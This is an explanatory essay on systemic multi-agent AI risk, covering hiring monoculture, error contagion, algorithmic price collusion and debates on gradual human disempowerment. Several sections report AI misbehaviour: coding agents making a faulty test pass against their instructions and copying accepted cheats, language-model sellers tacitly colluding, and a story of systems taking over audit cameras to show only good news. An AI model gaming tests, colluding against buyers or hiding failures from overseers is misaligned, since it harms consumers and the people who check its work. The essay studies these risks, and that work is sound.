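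The known losses are mostly small. In one example with three candidates, the total was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another with three firms, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. The effect also depends on how evaluators make mistakes. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a list has no effect. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm did better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own. Their theorem shows that a better tool can leave everyone worse off, but not that it usually does.

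*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms each hire in their own interest, they get at least half the best possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. This assumes that no hire has a negative value and, roughly, that each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. If the rankings can be badly biased, the loss has no such limit. Losing half the value would still be serious, but the result rules out a collapse caused by firms' self-interest alone when the advice is sound.

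Experiments with real CVs also suggest that the accuracy of models can matter more than their variety. When Kim and colleagues simulated a job market, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when each used one of the latest models from several companies, even though those models agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did.

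If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to choose its interviewees, around 20% got none, though some of them may not have suited any of the jobs. But the applicants who did find work tended to get jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the same few candidates received many offers and could choose among them.

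### Safe for each bank, dangerous for all

These hiring models add up the value of each hire, so they leave out any extra damage from many failures at once. In banking, that extra damage can exceed the individual losses combined. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines banks that protect themselves by spreading their money across different assets. This makes each bank safer, but if they all spread it in the same way, they become more likely to fail together.

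A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose two banks can lend to farms, hotels or both. In any year, each kind of loan has a 90% chance of losing nothing, a 9% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 1% chance of losing everything, and losses on the two kinds are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than a quarter of its money.

| | One bank lends to farms, the other to hotels | Both banks split their lending equally |
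|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| Chance that exactly one bank fails | 18% | 0% |
| Chance that both banks fail | 1% | 2.8% |

A bank that splits its lending between two kinds of loan survives a 30% loss on one kind. It fails only if one kind loses everything (a 1.99% chance) or both kinds lose 30% (a 0.81% chance). But the other bank holds the same loans, so it fails in the same years.

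An inspector who checked each bank separately would prefer the split, since it cuts a bank's chance of failure by almost three-quarters. But the public also has to consider the cost of both banks failing together. If a double failure costs *c* times as much as a single one, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01*c* when the banks specialise and 0.028*c* when they both split. Splitting is therefore better for the public only if *c* is below 10, and above that it makes the public worse off even though each bank is safer.

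Beale and colleagues found that the expected cost of multiple bank failures in their models depends largely on how much risk the banks carry and how different their holdings are. They suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another. Ross and colleagues see a similar conflict in the choice of AI models, where each firm gains by using the most capable one available even if a mixture would be safer for all of them. As with the banks, a mixture that includes weaker models will fail more often in small ways, so it is worth having only where a joint failure would do much more harm than the same failures spread out.

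## Harm that spreads between agents or arises from their incentives

Agents can fail together without exchanging messages. When they read and respond to one another's work, one agent's mistake can spread to others, a process called contagion. Agents that each pursue their owner's profit may settle on behaviour that harms outsiders, even if none of them makes a mistake.

### When a mistake reaches the next agent

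Suppose one of the bicycle firm's agents writes a wrong part number in a shared file. Four other agents read it, and each has a 20% chance of repeating the error in its own work, which four more agents read. The average number of new errors that each error causes is

*R* = *p* × *k*,

where *p* is the chance that a reader repeats the error and *k* is the number of readers. Here *R* is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The original error leads to 0.8 further errors on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the outbreak dies out after about five cases on average.

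If eight agents read each piece of work, *R* is 1.6 and the outbreak can keep growing. About 30% of such outbreaks still die out by chance, but the average number of new errors rises by 60% at each step and reaches about 110 at the tenth.

The model's disposition determines *p*, and the architecture determines *k*. With eight readers, the firm could bring *R* back to 0.8 by switching to a model that repeats errors half as often, or by letting half as many agents read each file. Lowering *p* from 20% to 10% would reduce an outbreak that could spread through the company to one of about five cases, though the same change might look like a modest improvement in a test of one agent.

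The formula assumes that every reader is new to the error, that all readers have the same *p* and decide independently, and that nobody corrects the file. In a real company the readers overlap, so an outbreak slows as fewer agents remain who haven't seen the error. An agent that sees the same wrong number in three places may also be more likely to believe it. *R* is therefore better at predicting whether an outbreak will grow than how large it will get. The formula also assumes that agents pass on copies of the original error, but they can set off different reactions in one another. In the flash crash of 2010, for example, automated selling triggered more automated selling.

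### How cheating spread

Vaid's study of cheating shows how closely real agents match this description. In 17 preregistered experiments (Vaid fixed the predictions and the analysis in advance), 20,111 agents running on six commercial models each had to write a program and check it against a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

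When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty, so contagion can't explain the increase. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents also cheated more when given that sentence. Without it, team agents cheated in only 4 of 68 cases (6%), so being in a team made no noticeable difference until agents had teammates' work to read.

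In later rounds, the cheating rate jumped to 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work. These teams ran freely, so the agents that saw cheats may also have had problems on which cheating was more tempting. In another experiment, Vaid wrote the record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it.

| OpenAI model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
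|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat still has a very large effect, although for Luna the effect is smaller than the comparison of 94% with 4% suggests. Further cheats added less. If each had swayed the same share of the remaining honest agents as the first, three would have brought Terra to about 89%. So *p* varies between models and depends on what an agent has already seen.

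Copying also depends on the system's architecture. When the record included an audit's reversal of the acceptance, Luna's copying rate fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that next read the record still cheated. Rejection removes the sign that cheating is allowed, but agents can still learn from the record how to pass the test. Removing rejected cheats from the record might prevent this, but Vaid hasn't tested it.

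Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In another experiment, an honest agent left a note in the record, above its own code, saying that it had abandoned the task. The note had almost no effect. With it, 78 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without it.

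To test whether cheating would spread further, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which read the previous round's code from six neighbours. One agent was planted to always cheat and 64 to always be honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

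Multiplying 44% by six does not give *R*, because some of these agents had several cheating neighbours and the same agent could cheat in round after round. The planted agent also did not start all the cheating. Its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so even if all six had copied it, most of the 11% would need another explanation. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did with an empty record, which suggests that seeing honest work fail can also lead agents to cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so whether cheating spreads also depends on the task.

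Agents could carry the habit of cheating over to new problems. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%, which suggests that starting a new conversation is an easy way to interrupt the spread.

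All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of what happens after a cheat appears than of how often one appears. The ranking of models may also be unstable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in these experiments, but Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

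### Why sellers gain by holding back

In Vaid's experiments the agents broke a rule. Agents can also do harm while following their instructions well, if those instructions reward it.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each chooses how much to produce, and the price is 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is their combined output. If the firms make *q*₁ and *q*₂ units, the first earns *q*₁(100 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is highest when *q*₁ = (100 − *q*₂)/2. The second firm faces the same problem. Both firms maximise their earnings given the other's output only when each makes about 33.3 units, and each then earns about 1,111. If each made 25 instead, the price would rise to 50 and each would earn 1,250.

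| | Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 | 2,222 |
| Both hold back | 25 | 25 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| A breaks ranks | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 1,406 | 938 | 1,953 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. When the two firms hold back, this surplus falls by 972, while the firms together gain only 278.

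If the firms meet only once, each earns more by not cooperating. If they meet repeatedly, firm B can threaten to return to competing permanently if firm A stops cooperating. A would then gain 156 once and lose 139 in every later round. This threat deters A as long as A values profit in each round at least 53% as much as profit in the round before. The firms do not need to agree or communicate, but each must be able to see what the other did and expect it to react.

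### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

Whether software would find such an arrangement by itself was unclear until Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each kept a table of scores *Q*(*s*, *a*) for charging price *a* after seeing the previous pair of prices *s*. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 pairs and 3,375 scores. After earning a profit *π*, a program replaced the relevant score with

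(1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the new pair of prices and the maximum is over the next price *a*′. The number *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* is the weight on future profit. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the prices with the highest scores.

Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. Yet with two firms, profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning settings. In the most closely studied setting, the figure was 85% for two firms, 64% for three and 56% for four.

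Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices usually rose back to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that was forced to cut its price lost more profit than it gained. Programs that gave little weight to future profit, or had no memory of past prices, ended up with prices much closer to the competitive level. These results are what one would expect if the threat of a price war kept prices high.

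### Real collusion or poor learning

Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington, who counts high prices as collusion only if firms reward one another for keeping prices high and punish those that lower them. Without these rewards and punishments, the firms' pricing programs may just have failed to find a better strategy, and a firm would soon replace such a program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts this view with that of Abada and colleagues, who hold that high prices harm consumers whatever their cause.

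By Harrington's standard, the crucial evidence is the price war that follows a forced price cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same price wars. They then switched off the programs' learning and ran further tests.

When researchers forced one program to raise its price, the other cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did when undercut. A cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging more. The researchers also matched the programs with a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut, then competed permanently. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this rival and lost its cooperation.

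A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which supports the original result. But when a program's prices were planned over a longer period using knowledge of how its partner would react, the best plan raised its profit by 17.5% on average. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour had settled, as in the original study. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find the profitable plan.

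Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment, but would be odd if prices were simply returning to their previous level. Pairs of programs with harsher price wars also tended to earn more.

The best evidence that the programs did not learn a general rule of punishment comes from swapping their partners. A program that had learned to punish price cuts should be able to do so with a new rival. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. Prices fell just as far when the new partners had previously settled on the same price, so the drop does not seem to come from each program punishing any price other than the one it had settled on. The programs seem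 to have learned a habit that worked with one partner and deterred only the simplest kind of undercutting.

Buyers pay equally high prices under either explanation, but the explanation matters for the remedy. Swapping the programs' partners breaks up a habit, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues did this and let the programs keep learning, profits collapsed and then partly recovered. The explanation also matters for detection. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning firms can keep prices high indefinitely without any punishment, so a regulator who looked only for price wars would miss them.

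### Would it happen in a real market?

Q-learning is slow. Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting, or 97 years if prices change hourly. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel saw "no immediate reason for alarm" in *Artificial Collusion*. The published version concludes that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter to a firm, and criticises the assumption that competitors commit to the same algorithm and start it at the same moment.

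Newer methods can reach collusion faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used programs that apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. They could reach collusion within about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. Faster learning didn't make collusion reliable, because the resulting punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the tests. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) also describes more advanced programs whose behaviour is consistent with reward and punishment.

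The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Frick reports that Assad and colleagues found average margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. When only one station adopted them, its margins didn't change significantly. A systemic harm should produce this pattern, since the software raised margins only when nearby competitors used it too. But we can't tell from margins alone whether punishment, habit or something else kept prices up.

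### Language models as sellers

Language models can arrive at high prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used and told each agent to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. The same happened with the newer GPT-5.2.

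The wording of the instructions made a big difference. When agents were told not to take actions that would undermine profitability, their profits came close to those of a monopoly. When they were told that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, they set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Neither set of instructions mentioned cooperation, so a lawyer reading them might see nothing wrong.

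Fish and colleagues also tested whether worry about a price war was raising the agents' prices. The agents wrote notes to themselves, some of which warned against starting a price war. The researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with one such warning and let it set its price again. The agent then chose a substantially higher price. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The experiment shows that worry about a price war can raise prices, but not that the rival would have started one.

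In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents act as firms and choose how much of two products to make. In the main version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each product was 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* was the total quantity of that product. If both firms compete in both products, each earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, each can earn 1,800, while buyers' surplus falls by a third. In one run with GPT-4.1, the agents divided the products completely and buyers' surplus fell to 73% of the competitive level.

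Many of the six models tested divided the markets, but only a few also restricted output enough to harm buyers. Some specialisation is efficient when each firm is better at making one product, but agents in another run still divided the markets when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Nobody told the agents to collude, but the instructions did point them towards leaving a market by saying that making none of a product "may be justified" if this was more profitable. Lin and colleagues infer that agents stayed out of a market they had left because they expected retaliation, but the study didn't test this by forcing one agent to return and observing the other's response. Others have since used this game to test sanctions against collusion, as in *Institutional AI* (2026).

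Most of these experiments paired identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use different models, instructions and information, and that any of these differences might disrupt coordination. Fish and colleagues' results held when the firms used different pricing agents, so using different agents isn't enough on its own to reliably prevent collusion.

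The information agents receive may matter more. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that set a price every period after reading the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that updated their pricing plans only every 25 or 50 periods, using summaries of their own results, moved close to the competitive price.

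To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with less similar products. The two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary. Prices stayed high when the researchers asked for a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

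A rival could also exploit the high prices. One conventional learning program, which could work out from the rival's prices what every other price would have earned, priced just below the language model and took 71% of the profits over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging its high price. As with Q-learning, a capable rival could therefore end the high prices, at least in this market. But Bichler and colleagues' results also suggest that two sellers who both use language models would earn more if each model could see the other's prices, and the sellers decide what their agents see.

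## Whether aligned systems could still cause a catastrophe

Experimenters have so far measured only small harms: a few missed jobs, some dishonest code, and prices somewhat above the competitive level. Someone could have stopped each of these by ending the simulation or switching off the agents. A catastrophe would require the harm to keep growing and people to fail to stop it. Several researchers argue that AI systems could together cause one even if each did what its owner wanted. They are mostly concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

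### Companies that stop needing people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In it, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that automate their decisions negotiate and build faster, so their rivals copy them or fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another, and eventually form a self-sufficient network that Critch calls a production web. Consumers get many cheap goods. By the time people agree that the firms are working against humanity's long-term interests, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, and humans die out.

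The argument behind the story has five premises:

1. Competition rewards companies that hand decisions to AI and punishes those that hold back.
2. Automated companies can eventually supply one another with everything they need.
3. People don't stop the process while they still can. Cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones.
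4. Once the companies no longer need people, nothing in the competition protects what only people need.
5. The process doesn't depend on any particular company or AI system. If someone fixes or closes one, another takes over its role.

Critch calls a process that fits the fifth premise "robust" and "agent-agnostic", and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than keeping one member away. Critch suggests that reducing the pressure to compete might similarly be easier than aligning or shutting down one company's systems after another, though both kinds of work are valuable.

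To illustrate the fifth premise, Critch retells the story in different versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate instead of being left behind. Every version ends the same way, but Critch chose that ending, so the versions explain the premise without providing evidence for it.

Critch also describes a much shorter route to disaster. Two hostile countries each build a system that detects attacks and retaliates with the country's full arsenal. One system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, and the resulting war kills everyone. Each government got the policy it asked for, but the two policies together allowed one error to start the war. The same could happen if people made the final decision under orders to trust the system. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, and so would an agreement not to retaliate automatically. This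 scenario doesn't depend on a self-sufficient machine economy, so it has fewer doubtful steps than the production web.

### Would aligned systems raise the alarm?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the production web story doesn't explain what happened to the shareholders. A company whose AI served its owners would also automate, trade with other automated companies and reinvest most of its income. But it would do this to make its owners better off, and they could spend the proceeds on food and clean water. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why the owners never get to use any of it. If oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for a factory.

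An aligned chief executive would also warn the board long before that, and governments would hear similar warnings from their own AI advisers. A handful of countries control most of the world's computing and military power, and their leaders want to survive, so they have the means and the motive to force a slowdown.

Critch answered with a story about a company whose AI chief executive follows its instructions throughout. At first, the AI meets its board regularly so that the members can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, and when rival boards hold fewer of them, this board does the same, although the AI warns that it will serve the board less well as a result. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back, but any board that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals.

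According to Christiano, an AI is misaligned if it keeps its owners content with each decision while leading them further from what they want. Alignment research exists to prevent this kind of failure.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "almost perfect" up to "perfect", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that any one of a million independent failures would be fatal, so it overstates the risk if people or other systems can correct most failures.

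If alignment means doing what the user intends, whether the AI in the boardroom case is aligned depends on what it tells the board. If it clearly forecasts that their current course will kill them, and the members continue because their rivals do, the AI has done its job and the boards have failed to reach an agreement. The AI has failed its owners if it offers only a vague caution about lower quality.

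Critch therefore has to assume that clear warnings would not produce an agreement, even among people who would die without one. There are precedents on both sides. Nuclear powers have not used their nuclear weapons on one another, but governments have been slow to limit climate change, which is gradual and largely harms other people. A slow loss of control might look more like climate change until late in the process.

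Christiano has to assume that AI systems will be well aligned and good at forecasting when it matters, and that powerful people will listen. Protecting human interests must also cost little in competition. A simple model helps to check this last assumption. Suppose each group's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of its income that it reinvests. If most of the economy reinvests a share *S* and one group reinvests *s*, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor *G*, the group's wealth has grown by

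*G*^(*s*/*S*).

If others reinvest 99% of their income while the economy grows 10,000-fold, a group that reinvests 95% keeps about 69% of its original share of the world's wealth. A group that reinvests only half its income keeps about 1% of its original share, but it is still about 105 times richer than when it started.

That would be plenty for buying manufactured goods, which get cheaper as factories improve. But the supply of land is fixed, so people would have to outbid owners whose wealth had grown 10,000-fold. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for things machines can make than for scarce resources that people and machines compete for. The model also assumes that nobody takes the group's property by force or by changing the law.

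The two positions are closer than they first appear. Critch accepted during the debate that the catastrophe requires failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make it much less plausible. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that choosing not to hand work to AI might be "a very hard coordination problem".

In Christiano's similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people can no longer understand the automated economy and judge AI systems by their results. Some systems commit fraud, so people add more cameras, audits and penalties. Eventually the systems take over the cameras and records, which then show only good news. Every system is misaligned, because each one tries to make things look good to people rather than actually make them good. But people also keep relying on the systems because any country that stopped alone would fall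 behind militarily.

Christiano and Critch therefore disagree mainly about which failure further research should address. Christiano favours work on alignment, while Critch favours work on how companies and countries can reach agreements, partly because companies already have strong reasons to make their own AI obey them. The production web, as Critch now describes it, gives weak support to the claim that perfectly aligned systems could destroy humanity and better support to the claim that imperfect alignment becomes much more dangerous under competition.

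### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts less weight on companies and more on why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions also depend on people to function. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and labour has received close to 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the damage they could do.

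If AI did most of this work, institutions would need people less. People would also have less deliberate control over institutions, since a strike achieves little when nobody needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less accountable for the same reason.

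"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that problems in one part of society would spread to others. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would protect people's living standards but make them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. All of this could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did its job as instructed.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people get richer but have less and less say in how the world develops. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

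Much of this risk is structural rather than systemic in the sense defined earlier, because it comes from how AI changes the incentives of governments and companies. A single AI company that replaced every worker could weaken the link between taxes and representation without any interaction between AI systems. Interaction matters more in the later stages, for example when automated companies trade and lobby too fast for people to follow.

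### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could give them more effective control over their circumstances. It also suggests that society could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas it may be too late to respond once an AI takeover or a coup is apparent.

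The first objection is right about many decisions. Someone who hires a good lawyer usually gains control over a dispute, but only while she can dismiss the lawyer. Handing over a decision is much riskier when nobody can take it back. The second objection assumes that people will still be able to respond, which would require votes, money or the ability to withhold their labour. If the argument is right, they will lose these, so much depends on whether they notice while they can still act.

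Aligned advisers could help them notice. But if a citizen has one AI adviser and the government has ten thousand, the citizen will be at a disadvantage even if every adviser is loyal to its client. Owning shares in AI companies would help too, if ownership were widespread and secure. Kulveit and colleagues note, however, that England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

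Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the resistance that would slow or reverse the decline. In Jedlička's view, people respond to what they think a technology means, form movements and fight over it, often before its full effects arrive. This criticism is a little harsh on Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, and that automated security forces could stop unrest before it began.

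Still, the complaint identifies a gap, because feedback that makes matters worse doesn't necessarily lead to collapse. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, which makes them lose 5 points of political influence, which makes them lose another 2.5 points of economic influence, and so on. Each economic loss is 25% of the one before, so the economic losses add up to 10 + 2.5 + 0.625 + … = 13.3 points. If people started with 100 points, each economic loss would have to be at least 90% of the one before for them to lose everything. Strikes and new laws would shrink each loss further. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that losses in one area cause losses in another, but they don't show that the effect is anywhere near that strong.

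Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict, so a society that resists gradual disempowerment might avoid it and still suffer a great deal.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophes

These arguments are easy to overlook if one pictures a catastrophe as a single event. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it passes a critical threshold.

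A power grid with 20% spare capacity illustrates how small problems could combine to cause a catastrophe. Five separate problems each use up four percentage points of that capacity without causing a blackout. With no spare capacity left, the extra demand on an ordinary hot afternoon causes one. An investigator who looked only at the last step would blame the weather and miss the five earlier problems.

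As Jedlička summarises it, Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together these wear down society's ability to recover until a chain of events leads to irreversible collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that doesn't require a collapse, in which institutions could keep running smoothly while ceasing to serve people.

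The speed of a catastrophe is little evidence of whether the AI systems involved were aligned, or whether they interacted. The accidental war between automated defences would be sudden, but it would require two systems to interact. Manipulation by one popular assistant could build up over years and still be a behavioural risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. But in its worked example, AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs, which could happen without those agents affecting one another.

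Kasirzadeh's distinction is more useful for deciding what to monitor. A safety test that looks for one disastrous act would miss harms that are individually tolerable. But a long list of such harms doesn't establish an accumulative catastrophe, since people also repair damage. The damage would have to build up faster than society recovers, and both rates are hard to estimate.

### General ability without a general model

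The production web depends on a group of companies being able to do together what no single company could. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to AI's abilities in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to one system that can do any task people routinely do. The researchers argue that this range of abilities may first appear in a group of narrower agents, an idea they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

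One example is a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent coordinates the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The group can produce the report even if none of its members could do so alone.

They expect such groups to form for economic reasons. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, and many specialised agents appear. Shared technical standards let these agents find one another and exchange work. General ability could then emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better coordinating program. People might also do a few narrow tasks for the group while the agents set the goals.

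Testing models one at a time could miss dangers that arise only when agents act in combination. Four agents that each fail a test of hacking ability might still carry out a major cyberattack together, and two agents whose permissions are harmless separately could jointly pay a fake supplier. A new coordinator could also greatly increase what a thousand existing agents can do, without any change to their models.

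Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest looking for "collective capability signatures". The main one is a group routinely solving tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Another is the formation of stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Checking for the first means testing the group as well as its members, so single models still need to be tested. The researchers' proposed remedies, mainly controlled markets for agents, concern the design of the system in which agents interact.

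Part of the hypothesis is already out of date. When it was published, most models couldn't reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a single agent with a search engine and programming tools can write a financial report. General ability is therefore less likely now to appear first in a group of weak agents. The testing problem remains, because strong agents can also combine their abilities and because cheaper specialist agents are still attractive.

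A group of AI systems might have general abilities that no single system has, just as a research institute can do what none of its staff could do alone. Such a "patchwork AGI" could be useful and obedient, but developers might not notice when the group becomes capable of causing much greater harm.

### Which steps anyone has tested

Experiments support some of the smaller steps in these arguments, but the steps that would turn a limited loss into a permanent one rest mainly on reasoning and historical comparison.

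| Step | Where it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that follow their owners' instructions can harm outsiders | Critch, Kulveit and colleagues | Experiments with AI sellers told to maximise profit |
| A group can behave worse than a single agent running on the same model | Critch | Experiments, though a newer model nearly closed the gap in some tasks |
| A group can do what no member can | Critch, Tomašev and colleagues | Proof and experiments for particular tasks, argument for general ability |
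| Competition makes companies give up oversight they would like to keep | Critch, Kulveit and colleagues | Argument and historical comparison |
| Automated companies can sustain themselves without people | Critch | Argument |
| Losses of human influence reinforce one another until they are irreversible | Kulveit and colleagues | Argument and historical comparison, such as oil states |
| AI systems will warn people, who will act in time | Christiano | Mixed results on warnings, argument about people's response |

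The last row is as important as the others, because Christiano's reply also depends on an untested step. In tests, leading models working in small teams nearly always report a teammate's misconduct, which is encouraging. A real hacking incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, is less encouraging. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that the agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack but continued anyway. One of them wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR classed this as misalignment, so the incident shows that one cannot yet count on agents to stop when they know they should, but not that aligned agents would stay silent.

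Estimates of the overall probability are mostly personal judgement because so many of the steps are untested. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely beginning in the 2030s. Experiments so far don't come close to supporting a figure that high, though they don't rule it out either.

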